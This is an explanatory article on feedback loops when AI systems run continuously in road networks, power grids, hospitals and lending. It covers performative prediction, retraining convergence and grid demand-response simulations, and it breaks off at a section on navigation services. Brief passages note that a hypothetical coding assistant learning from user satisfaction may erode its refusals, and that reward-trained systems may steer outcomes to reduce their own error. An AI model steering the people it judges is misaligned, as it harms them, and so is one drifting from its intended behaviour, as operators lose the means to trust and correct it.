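# Feedback effects of AI systems that run continuously in infrastructure and institutions

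## AI systems that run without stopping, and how their actions come back to them

Some AI systems run without a break inside road networks, power grids, buildings, hospitals, police forces, markets and offices. They take in readings or records, produce a forecast, a recommendation or a command, and take in new readings a second or a month later. By then, people and machines have acted on the output, so the new readings partly reflect the system's own effects. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's output changes its later input. Engineers have worked with such loops since at least the 1920s, mostly in machines whose behaviour they could describe with equations. The behaviour of drivers, patients and office staff is harder to describe this way, and many AI systems also learn from the records these people leave behind.

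A navigation service provides a simple example of a feedback loop. *Google Maps 101* (Lau, 2020) describes the first half. Phones in moving cars send their locations to Google Maps, which combines them to estimate current traffic on each road. Live traffic is a poor guide to conditions 50 minutes into a trip, so the service also keeps a history of traffic on each road. A Californian freeway, for example, may typically flow at 65 miles an hour between six and seven in the morning and at 15 to 20 in the late afternoon. A machine-learning model uses both the live data and the history to forecast traffic, and the service offers a lighter route when the model predicts heavy traffic. According to Google's developer documentation, forecasts for short trips depend mostly on live data, while those for the distant parts of long trips depend more on the history.

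Lau's account ends with a driver who avoids a jam and gets to a doctor's appointment on time, but the feedback continues. That driver is now on the other road with everyone else who took the same advice, and their phones report from there. The service measures a faster freeway and a slower side road, and bases its next recommendations on those speeds. If it sends thousands of drivers off the freeway at four every afternoon, the historical record will show a freeway that flows well at four, and a planner who looked only at the record would not know that the good speed depends on the detour. The effects come back within minutes through the live readings and over weeks through the history. *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) found in simulation that the effect on a whole city depends on the adoption rate, the share of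 drivers who follow the service.

### Gain and delay

Feedback loops are not inherently harmful. A thermostat, for example, compares the room's temperature with the set temperature and runs the heater until the two match. Without this loop, the heater would have to follow a timetable and could not adjust if someone opened a window. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary on the companion site to a control-engineering textbook, lists this robustness among the main reasons for using feedback. It also lists drawbacks, including that feedback can make a system unstable and lets sensor errors affect everything the system does. For example, a thermostat mounted above a radiator will keep the rest of the house cold.

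The thermostat's feedback is damping, which means it shrinks a deviation. Amplifying feedback enlarges one, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. Engineers usually call these "negative" and "positive" feedback. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* that other fields use those words for bad and good outcomes, which is nearly the opposite of the engineering sense, since engineers tend to want negative feedback.

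How strongly a loop amplifies or damps a change depends on its gain, which is the size of the returning response divided by the size of the change that caused it. Suppose roadworks push 100 extra cars an hour onto a street, and each change in the count causes another change half as large one round later. The gain is 0.5. If each returning change points the same way as the original, the total is 100 + 50 + 25 + …, so the increase levels off at 200 extra cars an hour. If the response opposes the change that caused it, because drivers see the queue and stay away, the total is 100 − 50 + 25 − …, or about 67 extra cars an hour. A steady push of size *d* ends at *d*/(1 − *g*), where *g* is the gain, written with a minus sign if the response opposes the push. This formula works only when *g* is between −1 and 1.

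Outside that range the sum never settles. At *g* = 1.2 the count grows with every round until something else, such as a full street, stops it. At *g* = −1.5 the running total goes from 100 extra cars to 50 fewer than usual, then to 175 extra, then to about 163 fewer. Each correction is in the right direction but too large, so a loop designed to damp disturbances amplifies them.

A common reason why this happens is delay, the time between an action and the return of its effect. In an essay reprinted by Nonprofit Quarterly, the systems analyst Donella Meadows says the length of a delay is probably the most common critical number in a system, and recalls a fourth-floor bathtub whose water heater was in the basement. Someone who turns the tap and feels no change turns it further, and by the time the hot water arrives, it is scalding. Each turn is reasonable, but the corrections pile up because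 each comes before the effect of the last one. A navigation service has the same problem when it keeps sending cars to a side road until the slowdown appears in its data.

The arithmetic above assumes that the response stays proportional at every size, which isn't true of real loops. Pagan and colleagues note that saturation (a street can hold only so many cars) can stabilize an amplifying loop, and that the same system can amplify under some conditions and damp under others. A gain measured in light Sunday traffic may not hold during Monday's rush hour.

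### Four routes back

The effects of an AI system's actions return to it through the physical state of the world, recorded data, people's behaviour and the organisation that uses it. Several of these channels usually operate at once.

An AI system's actions affect its later inputs most directly through physical conditions, such as traffic on a road, load on a grid or the temperature of a room. When a program that controls a building's cooling chills the air at noon, the temperature it reads at one o'clock is largely the result of that cooling. This feedback can happen without an archive and without anyone changing their mind.

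Recorded data can affect a model's later decisions once someone retrains the model on them. A firm that screens job applicants with a model finds out how well the people it hires perform, but not how the people it rejected would have performed. When the firm retrains the model, the model's earlier choices have determined which examples are in the data. Pagan and colleagues find the same gap in lending, where a bank observes repayment only on the loans it grants. They also note that if new examples enter the training data regardless of what the model decided, retraining on them gives the system memory but does not create this kind of feedback loop.

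People also respond to decisions and to rules they know about. When a college publishes its admission rule, applicants work towards it. Some study harder and arrive better prepared, so the score is as informative as before. Others take a test-taking course that raises little besides their score, so the college is now partly selecting for people who took the course. A group with low admission rates one year may also send fewer applications the next. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes how this route combines with the data route in online recommendation. Users' choices produce the data that train the recommender, which influences their next choices, and those are used in the next round of training. Pedreschi and colleagues count navigation services among the recommenders.

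Feedback through the organisation's own rules and staffing is the slowest kind and probably the hardest to see in data. Some hospitals use a model to estimate how likely a patient is to come back soon after discharge. A high score can trigger follow-up care that prevents the predicted return. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) uses this as an example of performative prediction, in which a prediction influences the outcome it predicts. Suppose the hospital keeps the model for five years, writes the trigger into its discharge procedure and moves nurses to follow-up work. The model is then scoring patients in a hospital that its earlier scores have changed, where the low readmission rate depends on those nurses. A manager who sees the low rate and cuts their posts may push it back up, even though the model has not changed.

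### Changes inside the deployed system

The system itself may also change after deployment, and each kind of change leaves different evidence for anyone who wants to check on it.

In *periodic retraining*, the familiar kind, the developer trains a model, freezes its weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs), tests it and releases it. Conversations with users do not change the weights, but the developer may later use data from them to train a new version, which is tested and released in the same way. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes this as the normal life cycle of a large language model. Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, says it trains its Composer model on users' interactions and produces a new checkpoint, or saved version, every five hours. This is still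 retraining in steps, but it leaves only about five hours to test each version before the next one arrives.

In *learning during operation*, a system's weights change while people are using it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant. Some users object when it refuses a request, and most of those who object have a legitimate purpose. If the assistant updates on whatever satisfies users, it will refuse less and less, even though nobody set out to attack it. The Initiative wrote in January 2026 that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, did not yet learn this way at scale, so for those models the example is still a forecast.

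A system with *stored memory* saves notes or documents and looks them up later, so its answer to the same request can change over time even though its weights stay the same. When the system wrote the notes itself, its output directly becomes its input. Stored memory is easier to repair than weights because an operator can delete a bad note, while nobody has a reliable method for removing one bad lesson from a model's weights.

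Finally, *operators* change the system by hand, often because conditions have changed. Lau reports that worldwide traffic fell by up to 50 percent when lockdowns began in early 2020. This was a distribution shift, a change in the statistical pattern of the inputs or outcomes that a model meets, and years of traffic history became poor predictors of current traffic. Google changed its models to favour patterns from the previous two to four weeks over anything older. The change was sensible, but it would also have sped up the slow half of the loop, because detours that the service itself caused would affect its forecasts sooner.

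### The frozen model in a moving world

A model that undergoes none of these changes can still be in a feedback loop, because its actions change its surroundings and therefore its later inputs. A simple thermostat learns nothing, but it heats a room and then responds to the new temperature. A navigation model with fixed weights redirects cars and then receives their speeds as input.

The results of running a frozen model can change over time, because the inputs it receives can drift even though its weights stay the same. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that an evaluation of a frozen model remains valid until the next version, while an evaluation of a model that learns in use goes out of date. That is right about what the model will do with a given input, but an operator usually wants to know how well things will go once the system is running, which depends on which inputs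 arrive.

Fybish and Susnjak distinguish drift with outside causes, such as an ageing population, from drift caused by the model's own deployment. A triage system may change which patients come to the hospital without changing the link between symptoms and illness. The readmission model changes the link between patients' data and the outcome it predicts, because patients who would once have come back no longer do. The two kinds of drift may look alike on a dashboard, but they need different remedies. After drift from outside, the developer can retrain on fresh data and expect the new model to fit until outside conditions change again. After drift that the model caused, the retrained model gives different outputs, people respond to them, and the data may shift again.

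One-shot evaluations are poorly suited to measuring these feedback effects. They test a system once, on fixed data or in a fixed setting, and people assume the result will hold after deployment. Suppose a developer tests a routing model on last month's recorded trips. The test can measure whether the model would have forecast those travel times correctly, but it can't measure how the model's advice changes traffic, because no driver in the recorded data can act on that advice. Adding more recorded trips would make the forecast score more precise, but the effect on traffic would still be unmeasured.

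Pagan and colleagues advise against classing amplifying loops as dangerous and damping loops as safe. They ask instead whether the system converges, and whether the state it converges to is desirable. A system can converge to an undesirable state. They describe speech-recognition products that work less well for people with a foreign accent. Some of these users give up, so a larger share of the new recordings comes from native speakers. The next model fits native speakers even better, and more of the others leave. The loop may eventually settle, and the error rate among the remaining users would then look excellent, but the people who could have complained would be missing from the data.

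Outsiders are badly placed to catch such a case. Pedreschi and colleagues observe that the data available to researchers typically show what users chose but not what the platform had recommended to them beforehand, and that nobody outside knows how often platforms retrain. The operator has both pieces of information, but perhaps little reason to examine them while its metrics are good. Assessing a road network, a hospital or a market with an AI system running inside it therefore requires evidence of when the loop settles, at what state, and who would notice if that state were bad.

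## Models retrained on outcomes they have influenced

When a developer keeps retraining a model on data that the model has influenced, the updates may shrink until they stop, or they may never settle. Mathematicians have worked out conditions for both cases. Their theorems assume that people respond to predictions in a given way, but real borrowers, drivers or pupils may not respond that way.

### Whether a published forecast can come true

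The problem is older than machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that theory and statistics alone could not forecast the economy, because any forecast with enough authority and reach would change what people did. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the formal reply to 1954, when Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, argued that a forecaster can in principle account for how people react to the forecast.

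Suppose a candidate would win 62 percent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some voters favour an underdog, so she loses a fifth of a point for every point the published forecast is above 50. A published forecast of 62 percent would be wrong because it would reduce her share to 59.6 percent, but a forecast of 60 percent would reduce it to exactly 60.

A graph is enough to show Simon's general argument. It plots the outcome against the published forecast, both from 0 to 1, with a diagonal line where the two are equal. Any unbroken curve from the left edge of the square to the right edge must touch the diagonal somewhere, and a forecast at that point comes true. If the public's reaction has a sudden jump, the curve can skip over the diagonal, and there may be no correct forecast. There may also be several correct forecasts. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can come true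 because depositors believe it, and so can a forecast that the same bank will survive.

### The stable model and the optimal model

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) brought the problem of predictions that influence outcomes into machine learning, where a model makes a separate prediction for each person. In the paper, θ stands for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying the model. The model's *performative risk* is its average loss, or error, on D(θ).

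A *performatively stable* model is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. A *performative optimum* is a model with the lowest performative risk. A developer can check stability by comparing models on the same current data, but checking optimality requires comparing each model on the data its own deployment would produce.

A biased-coin example from Perdomo and colleagues shows how far apart the two can be. Each person has a feature *x*, which is +1 or −1. The outcome is 1 with probability 1/2 + μ*x* + εθ*x*, the model predicts 1/2 + θ*x*, and the loss is the squared error. μ is the link between feature and outcome without any model, and ε is how strongly predictions push outcomes towards themselves. For example, outcome 1 could mean that a borrower repays, with a bank charging less interest to people it predicts are more likely to repay. The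 values used here are μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3.

The bank starts with θ = 0, which predicts a 50 percent chance of repayment for everyone. In the +1 group 60 percent repay, so the best fit is θ = 0.1. The bank deploys that model, the +1 group gets cheaper loans, and 63 percent now repay. Retraining gives θ = 0.13, then 0.139, and θ eventually settles at μ/(1 − ε) = 0.143. This is the formula for a steady push in a feedback loop, *d*/(1 − *g*), with ε as the gain.

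The optimum is elsewhere, at μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.25, because squared error has two parts. One is the squared gap between the predicted and the true probability. The other is the unpredictability of the outcome, which is highest when the odds are even.

| Model | Predicted repayment, +1 group | Actual repayment, +1 group | Error from the gap | Error from unpredictability | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
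| Start, θ = 0 | 50% | 60% | 0.0100 | 0.2400 | 0.2500 |
| Stable, θ = 0.143 | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0 | 0.2296 | 0.2296 |
| Optimum, θ = 0.25 | 75% | 67.5% | 0.0056 | 0.2194 | 0.2250 |

The optimal model's predictions are wrong by 7.5 points for every borrower, while the stable model's are exactly right on average. The optimal model still has lower risk because its exaggerated predictions push repayment further from even odds. This makes the outcome more predictable, which reduces error by more than the exaggeration adds. A bank that deployed the optimal θ = 0.25 would lose this advantage through ordinary retraining, because repeated refitting would give 0.175, then 0.1525, and eventually the stable value of 0.143.

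### When retraining settles

The central theorem of Perdomo and colleagues uses three quantities. *Sensitivity*, ε, limits how far the data distribution can move when the model's parameters move by one unit, where the distance between two distributions is the least amount of shifting that would turn one into the other. *Smoothness*, β, limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point or a parameter moves by one unit. *Strong convexity*, γ, is the minimum curvature of the loss. If the loss is a valley with the best model at the bottom, a large γ means steep sides, so the bottom moves less when the data shift.

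Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model whenever ε is less than γ/β. If two models are one unit apart, the data they produce differ by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, this change moves its minimum by at most εβ/γ. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. This factor is an upper bound on the gain of the retraining loop, and when it is below 1, the distance to the stable model shrinks every round. In the loan example the gain is 0.3, so three rounds leave less than 3 percent of the original distance.

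Weak influence also keeps the stable and optimal models close together. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between them is at most proportional to ε if the loss also changes at a limited rate as data points move.

Without the theorem's conditions, retraining may never settle. If the loss is linear, the best fit always lies at one end of the allowed range, and in one of the paper's counterexamples it alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however weak the model's influence. In another, the outcome drops from 1 to 0 when the model's parameter θ reaches 1/2. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists.

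Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a lender, using 18,357 real credit records and invented borrowers who could alter three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines. Retraining converged in a few rounds when the features were hard to alter and failed to converge when they were easy to alter. Since the borrowers followed a formula, the simulation checks the mathematics but gives little evidence about real borrowers. It does suggest that the conditions for convergence are stricter than necessary, so a loop that fails to meet them loses its guarantee but may still be stable. In a variant that makes one small adjustment per round instead of a full refit, none of the settings tested met the theorem's requirement for that method, yet the runs in which borrowers responded weakly converged.

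### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the gap between stable and optimal models to distinguish two ways of reducing error. A model can fit the population as it is (*learning*) or move the population to where the model's error is lower (*steering*).

Suppose the bank in the loan example replaces the stable model with the optimal one. On the existing records, the error rises from 0.2296 to 0.2411 because the new predictions are exaggerated. Once borrowers respond to their new interest rates, the error falls to 0.2250. An analyst who compared the two models on last year's records would see only the rise and would reject the model that does better once deployed. The bank can steer outcomes in this way without intending to, and systems trained by trial and reward may come to do the same.

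How much a firm can gain this way depends on how much it can influence people. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure called *performative power*, which is the largest average change in people's data that a firm could cause by choosing from a given set of actions. A firm with no performative power can learn from people's data but cannot change it. In a simple economic model, performative power is highest for a monopoly, increases with personalised predictions, and falls to zero when two firms with interchangeable services compete.

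An outsider can estimate a lower limit for this power by experiment, because the power is at least as large as the effect of any one action. One experiment used a browser extension to rearrange search results and found that consistently ranking the top result lower could distort its traffic by as much as 66 percent. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner combine that measurement with assumed figures in a thought experiment. They suppose that 80 percent of a site's search visitors come from Google, that 70 percent of those arrive while the site is in the top two results, and that the average effect in those two positions is a fifth smaller than 66 percent. Under these assumptions, Google could influence about 30 percent of the site's search traffic.

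The estimate also assumes no interference, meaning that treating one unit in an experiment does not affect the outcomes of others. This is reasonable for search, where users rarely see each other's clicks. It fails on roads, where the effect of sending one driver down a side street is little help in predicting what happens when ten thousand follow.

### Strong influence and sudden jumps

The original theorem covers weak and gradual influence, but many real decisions have cutoffs. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that offer extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a set value. It cites data from Wisconsin's public schools in which graduation rates jump at the cutoff. A tiny change in the model can move a pupil across the cutoff, so the response isn't gradual and a single stable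 model may not exist.

Even with a gradual response, a stable model can be very hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that once εβ/γ goes slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is, in the worst case, as hard as finding equilibria in general games. Computer scientists doubt that any fast method exists for doing that. The problem may be easier in typical loan or traffic applications.

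Farina and Perdomo avoid both obstacles by having the developer keep the models from all rounds and draw one at random for each new prediction. Their theorem requires a training method with *no regret*, meaning that its average loss over many rounds comes close to that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. This guarantee holds even if an opponent picks each round's data after seeing the current model, so it also holds however a population reacts to the model. The mixture is therefore stable on average, in that no fixed model would have done noticeably better on the data the mixture produced.

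This kind of stability is weaker than it may sound. Suppose the developer in the counterexample with the jump at 1/2 refits on the whole history instead of the latest round. Starting from 0, the models are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, approaching 1/2. The developer soon has no reason to change anything, but the outcome keeps switching between 0 and 1, so the people in the data are no better off than before. Each round of the search also changes how a school or bank treats people. To limit these changes, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) presents a method that reaches a stable mixture in fewer deployments.

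In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) takes another approach to strong influence. He assumes that part of every outcome, which he calls the stable signal, is independent of the model. For example, watch time on a video site might depend partly on a video's quality and partly on the site's own prediction, since the site promotes videos with high predictions. If average watch time is *a* × quality + *b* × prediction, plain retraining has a gain of *b*, so with *b* = 1.5 the predictions grow by half each round and never settle.

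Hardt adds a penalty δ on large predictions, which developers normally use to stop a model from fitting noise. The penalty divides the gain by 1 + δ. With *a* = 1, *b* = 1.5 and δ = 1, the gain is 0.75 and the predictions settle at twice the quality. Actual watch time is then four times the quality, so every prediction is half what it should be, but the videos are in the right order. Hardt concludes that retraining recovers the ranking but not the absolute numbers. The ranking may be enough for a video site, but a bank that sets interest rates needs accurate numbers. If only the order matters, the developer can drop the penalty and rescale the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round, which works for positive feedback of any strength.

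According to Hardt, if clicks depend 90 percent on the site's ranking and 10 percent on the item's quality, retraining will still eventually settle on quality. The gain is 0.9, meaning each round leaves 90 percent of the previous error, so it takes about 22 rounds to reduce the initial error to a tenth. That would take three weeks for a site that retrains daily and 22 years for a school district that retrains once a year.

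The result also depends on promotion helping all items equally. Suppose one video has quality 2 and gains little from promotion (*b* = 0.5), and another has quality 1 and gains a lot (*b* = 1.5). With δ = 1, the prediction for the first settles at 1.33 and the prediction for the second at 2, so the worse video ranks higher. Hardt gives the formula for such uneven effects and notes that its result may not align with the stable signal. He also assumes that every kind of item keeps appearing in the data, which isn't true of a video the site has stopped showing.

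In Hardt's equations, a stable model can be perfectly accurate and still rank the worst videos first. With *b* = 1.5 and no penalty, the only stable model predicts a watch time of −2 × quality, where watch time is measured from the average and so can be negative. Deploying this model produces a watch time of (1 − 3) × quality, or −2 × quality, exactly as predicted. Plain retraining moves away from this model, but Hardt also offers a shortcut that calculates the stable model from two rounds of retraining and deploys it directly. With influence this strong, the shortcut would lead to the reversed ranking.

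The same mathematics applies to language models trained partly on text that earlier models wrote, with real text as the stable signal. If a tenth of each round's training data is new real text and the rest comes from the latest model, the gap between the model's distribution and that of real text shrinks by a tenth per round and is almost gone after a hundred rounds. Developers more often keep their old data and add to it. If a tenth of each addition is real, and the first batch was as large as one round's additions, about two thirds of the gap remains after a hundred rounds. These figures assume unlimited samples, so they omit the rare material that can be lost when each model learns from a finite sample of the previous model's output.

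### Several predictors, one population

Navigation apps share roads and banks share borrowers, so one firm's data depend partly on other firms' models. Suppose two banks lend to the same people, and a one-point change in either bank's predictions moves repayment by 0.3 points. A bank that changes only its own model will measure a gain of 0.3, which looks safe. When both banks retrain on the same records, their models move together and the joint gain is 0.6. Both models settle where 75 percent of one group and 25 percent of the other repay. Each bank's predictions are then accurate, but the difference between the groups has grown from 20 points to 50. With four such banks, the gain is 1.2, and the predictions for the two groups move further apart with each retraining until they reach 0 or 100 percent.

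If each borrower instead deals with only one of the two banks, and both banks train on shared credit-bureau records, each bank accounts for a gain of 0.15 and the joint gain is still 0.3. Competition has halved each bank's influence without weakening the loop, so a regulator who measured the banks one at a time would underestimate the loop's strength.

Convergence results exist for this setting too. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) uses a condition under which all firms' models converge to a unique equilibrium. With only one firm, the condition reduces to ε < γ/β. Farina and Perdomo extend their mixtures to several firms without any condition on the response. They guarantee that no firm could reduce its own average loss by switching to a fixed model, but the guarantee does not cover borrowers.

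### What the theorems assume about people

In the basic framework, a population responds to a new model at once and in full, and has no memory. Perdomo and colleagues say that deploying the same model at two different times must produce the same data. A borrower who defaulted under a high interest rate breaks this rule, because the default stays on her record after the bank goes back to its old model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite a proof by Brown and colleagues of convergence for populations with memory, under a broader limit on sensitivity.

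Slow responses cause a more practical problem. In the loan example, the first two changes in θ are 0.1 and 0.03. Their ratio, 0.3, is the gain, which Hardt's shortcut uses to measure influence. If only a tenth of the borrowers' response happens in each round, the changes are 0.1 and 0.003, so the bank estimates a gain of 0.03 and expects the model to settle at 0.103. It will instead drift to 0.143 over many rounds. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that developers in practice stop retraining once the updates fall below some threshold. With slow borrowers, a threshold of 0.005 would stop the process after two rounds, with most of the feedback still to come.

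Outside events also distort this measurement. If the economy improves between the two rounds and μ rises from 0.1 to 0.12, the changes are 0.1 and 0.05, and the bank estimates a gain of 0.5. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) treats a mixture of outside and model-caused drift as the normal case. Convergence to one fixed model is then no longer a sensible goal, because the best model keeps changing.

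The theorems also assume that the sensitivity ε is known. It is a bound over all pairs of possible models, but a developer sees data only from the few models it has deployed. Even to estimate the local effect, the developer must record each prediction with the outcome that followed, and this may not be enough. If the model is a fixed and continuous function of a person's features, people with the same features always receive the same prediction, so the developer may be unable to tell from the data whether the features or the prediction caused the outcome. Adding some randomness to the predictions solves this, but a bank or a school would then have to explain why it treated two people with the same features differently.

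Whether retraining converges depends as much on how people respond to the model as on how strongly they respond. Economists often assume that everyone adjusts perfectly rationally to the published rule. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that retraining can converge under this assumption, but that the stable points disappear if even a small share of people don't act strategically. A convergence proof that relies on the assumption is therefore weak evidence that retraining will converge in any particular deployment.

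### Stable for the developer

The loss in these theorems measures the developer's error, so a stable model need not be good for the people it affects. In the single-bank example, the two groups' repayment rates differ by 20 percentage points when everyone gets the same prediction, by 28.6 under the stable model, and by 35 under the optimal one. Some people in the −1 group default because of the interest rate they were given based on their prediction. Their defaults appear in the bank's records as correct predictions, just as a forecast of death can look accurate after doctors have withdrawn treatment because of it.

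Choosing the optimal model over the stable one may leave the people it judges worse off. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite a finding that decision rules that are optimal when everyone responds rationally maximise "social burden", compared with rules based on a broad range of other assumptions about behaviour. Social burden is roughly the effort and expense people bear to get a favourable decision. Standard fairness constraints are not a reliable remedy either. In a model of lending that includes the harm a default does to the borrower, they did not always help the disadvantaged group in the long run.

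Retraining can also change who is in the population. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) models groups that grow when the system predicts them accurately and shrink when it doesn't. One group may take over, or several may coexist, and the paper links equilibrium to equal accuracy across groups. An accuracy audit at equilibrium could miss a group that had already left, such as speakers with foreign accents who gave up on speech recognition.

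Fybish and Susnjak describe two views on what developers should do about a model's influence on outcomes. One treats the influence as potentially beneficial and uses it deliberately, while the other tries to cancel it out. They cite the philosopher Donal Khosrowi, who finds both unsatisfactory. He argues that using the influence lets the developer's values into the predictions and can damage their credibility, while cancelling it gives up benefits such as a warning that prevents the harm it predicts.

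To check that a model is stable, a bank only has to fit a new model to current data and see whether it does any better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data at a stable point never contradict the model. Those data also can't show how borrowers would have fared under different predictions. To find that out, the bank would have to make different predictions for at least some borrowers.

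## Models and simulations of many controllers sharing a road network or power grid

Millions of small controllers on a power grid or road network may respond to the same price or traffic map within minutes. Together they can form an unstable loop even if each one measures a safe gain, as can banks that share borrowers, on a smaller scale. Researchers can't test every adoption rate on a real city or national grid, so most of the evidence comes from equations and computer simulations.

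### A price that arrives one step late

Suppose the price of electricity rises by 10 euros per megawatt-hour for every gigawatt (GW) of demand above the planned level. Suppose also that 1.6 million homes each have a device, such as a water heater, that responds to the price one step later. Each device uses 0.5 kilowatts less for every 10 euros above the normal price, and 0.5 kilowatts more for every 10 euros below it. A brief excess of 1 GW then leads to a cut of 0.8 GW, which is a gain of −0.8. The cut arrives after the excess has passed, so demand is now 0.8 GW too low. The price falls, the devices use more, and demand is then 0.64 GW too high. After ten steps the swings have shrunk to about 0.1 GW.

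With 2.2 million devices, the same 1 GW excess leads to a cut of 1.1 GW. The swings then grow by 10% at each step and reach 2.6 GW after ten steps. Each device behaves exactly as before, so a manufacturer who tested one on its own would find nothing wrong. The swings die out only with fewer than 2 million devices, the number at which the gain reaches −1.

The delay causes the trouble. If price and demand adjusted to each other instantly, 2.2 million devices would reduce a lasting excess of 1 GW to 0.48 GW. With the delay, 1 million devices reduce the same excess to 0.67 GW and 1.6 million reduce it to 0.56 GW, but the larger group takes much longer to settle. An operator who looked only at the final level would want to keep adding devices up to the limit.

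*Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) analysed this kind of loop for a whole electricity market. In the model, the grid operator forecasts demand for the next interval (five minutes in most American regions), finds the cheapest way to supply it, and charges households the cost of the last unit generated. The operator knows what the generators charge but not how much households value electricity, so the simplest forecast is that demand will stay the same. Households then respond to the new price, which makes the forecast wrong.

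Whether the market settles depends on two elasticities. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1 percent, and the price elasticity of supply is the percentage by which supply rises. Suppose they are 0.4 and 0.5. If demand goes up by 1 percent, the price must rise by 2 percent for supply to match, and this rise then reduces demand by 0.8 percent. The size of the gain is therefore 0.8, the ratio of the two elasticities. Roozbehani and colleagues prove that the market is stable if this ratio stays below 1 at every price.

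Prices and supply can become volatile well before that point. The proof gives an upper limit on the average change in supply from one interval to the next. This limit is proportional to 1/(1 − *r*), where *r* is the highest value of the ratio, so it is four times as high at *r* = 0.95 as at *r* = 0.8. A real market could be much less volatile than the limit allows, but a regulator who acts only once the market is unstable may have ignored years of growing swings.

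Roozbehani and colleagues tried to stabilize the market by forecasting demand from weighted averages over several earlier intervals instead of from the last interval's demand. In their simulations, none of these forecasts made the market settle from every starting point once the ratio exceeded 1.05. Small disturbances could still die out at ratios up to about 3, so a market could run smoothly for a long time and then fail to recover from a large shock.

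Customers who pay a fixed price help stabilize the market, because their demand does not change with the market price. In one worked example, the market was unstable when this fixed demand was low and stable when it was higher, with the other customers equally responsive in both cases. Real-time pricing for a small share of customers is therefore unlikely to cause severe instability, and a successful pilot with a few thousand homes is weak evidence that a scheme for everyone would work. The model leaves out congested power lines and limits on generator output. It also assumes that households respond only to the current price, which stops being true once they can store electricity.

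### Batteries that charge at the same moment

In *Collective effects and synchronization of demand in real-time demand response*, Han, Witthaut and colleagues (2022) simulated many households, each with a battery and an automatic controller. Every hour, the controller compares the market price with a price limit that falls as the battery fills. If the price is low enough, the controller buys electricity to supply the home and charge the battery. Otherwise, the home runs on the battery until it is empty. Each household's consumption varies independently and averages 0.5 kilowatts, but all the controllers receive the same price.

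This can cut a single household's average electricity cost by more than three quarters, given a large battery of 40 kilowatt-hours and the best settings.

But the batteries make the load on the grid more uneven. In the simulations, the total load never exceeded twice its average without batteries, because the ups and downs of individual homes cancelled out. With batteries, it was often close to either zero or its maximum. After a long period of high prices, all the batteries are empty, and they all start charging in the hour when the price drops. If each one charges at 2 kilowatts, the load per household jumps to about 2.5 kilowatts, five times the average. A drop from a very high price is enough to set off the charging, even if the new price is still fairly high. The surge can therefore come when electricity is still scarce, although the scheme is meant to reduce demand at such times.

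These surges appeared suddenly once the batteries exceeded a certain size. Increasing the size further made the surges rarer but higher, because the households concentrated their buying into fewer hours. Prices that changed slowly also made surges rarer, since the batteries ran out before the expensive period ended, but the households saved less money.

Han and colleagues generated the prices with a random process that matches the average and spread of German market prices from 2014 to 2020. Demand does not affect these prices, so the simulation shows synchronisation by a shared signal but not a complete feedback loop. In a real market, a surge in demand would raise the next price. The higher price might stop some of the charging, or it might start the alternation between too much and too little demand described in the example with 2.2 million devices. The simulated households also have identical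 batteries and settings, which probably makes them more synchronised than real households.

Nardelli and Kühnlenz (2017), in *Why Smart Appliances May Result in a Stupid Energy Grid?*, simulated a complete feedback loop on a very simple electric circuit. Their appliances, modelled on fridges, postpone their next cycle whenever the voltage is too low, and the voltage depends on how many appliances are running. When a sudden disturbance pushed the voltage below 98 percent of normal, all the appliances postponed their cycles together and the voltage rose sharply. They then came back on together, and the voltage dropped much further than it had the first time. The oscillation continued after the disturbance ended. The postponements were meant to stabilise the voltage, but the circuit would have been more stable without them.

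The same flaw has existed in a real grid without any AI. The frequency of a European grid rises above 50 hertz when supply exceeds demand, and German rules once required all solar panels to shut down at 50.2 hertz. This was reasonable when there were few panels. Nardelli and Kühnlenz report that as solar power spread, the rule could have removed up to 9 GW at once, about the output of ten large power stations, and caused a blackout in Europe. They also averaged more than a year of German frequency measurements by time of day and found spikes every hour and smaller ones every quarter hour, when trading periods change, which is evidence that a shared market timetable can synchronise equipment.

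### Navigation services in Florence, Milan and Rome

Drivers who use navigation services also respond to a shared signal, although each gets a route for their own trip. Cornacchia and colleagues simulated the busiest morning hour in three Italian cities with SUMO, an open-source program that models each car's movement through junctions, traffic lights and queues. They estimated the trips from GPS records of private cars, then requested a route for each trip from real navigation services. The six options were Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox, and TomTom's fastest, shortest and eco-friendly routes.

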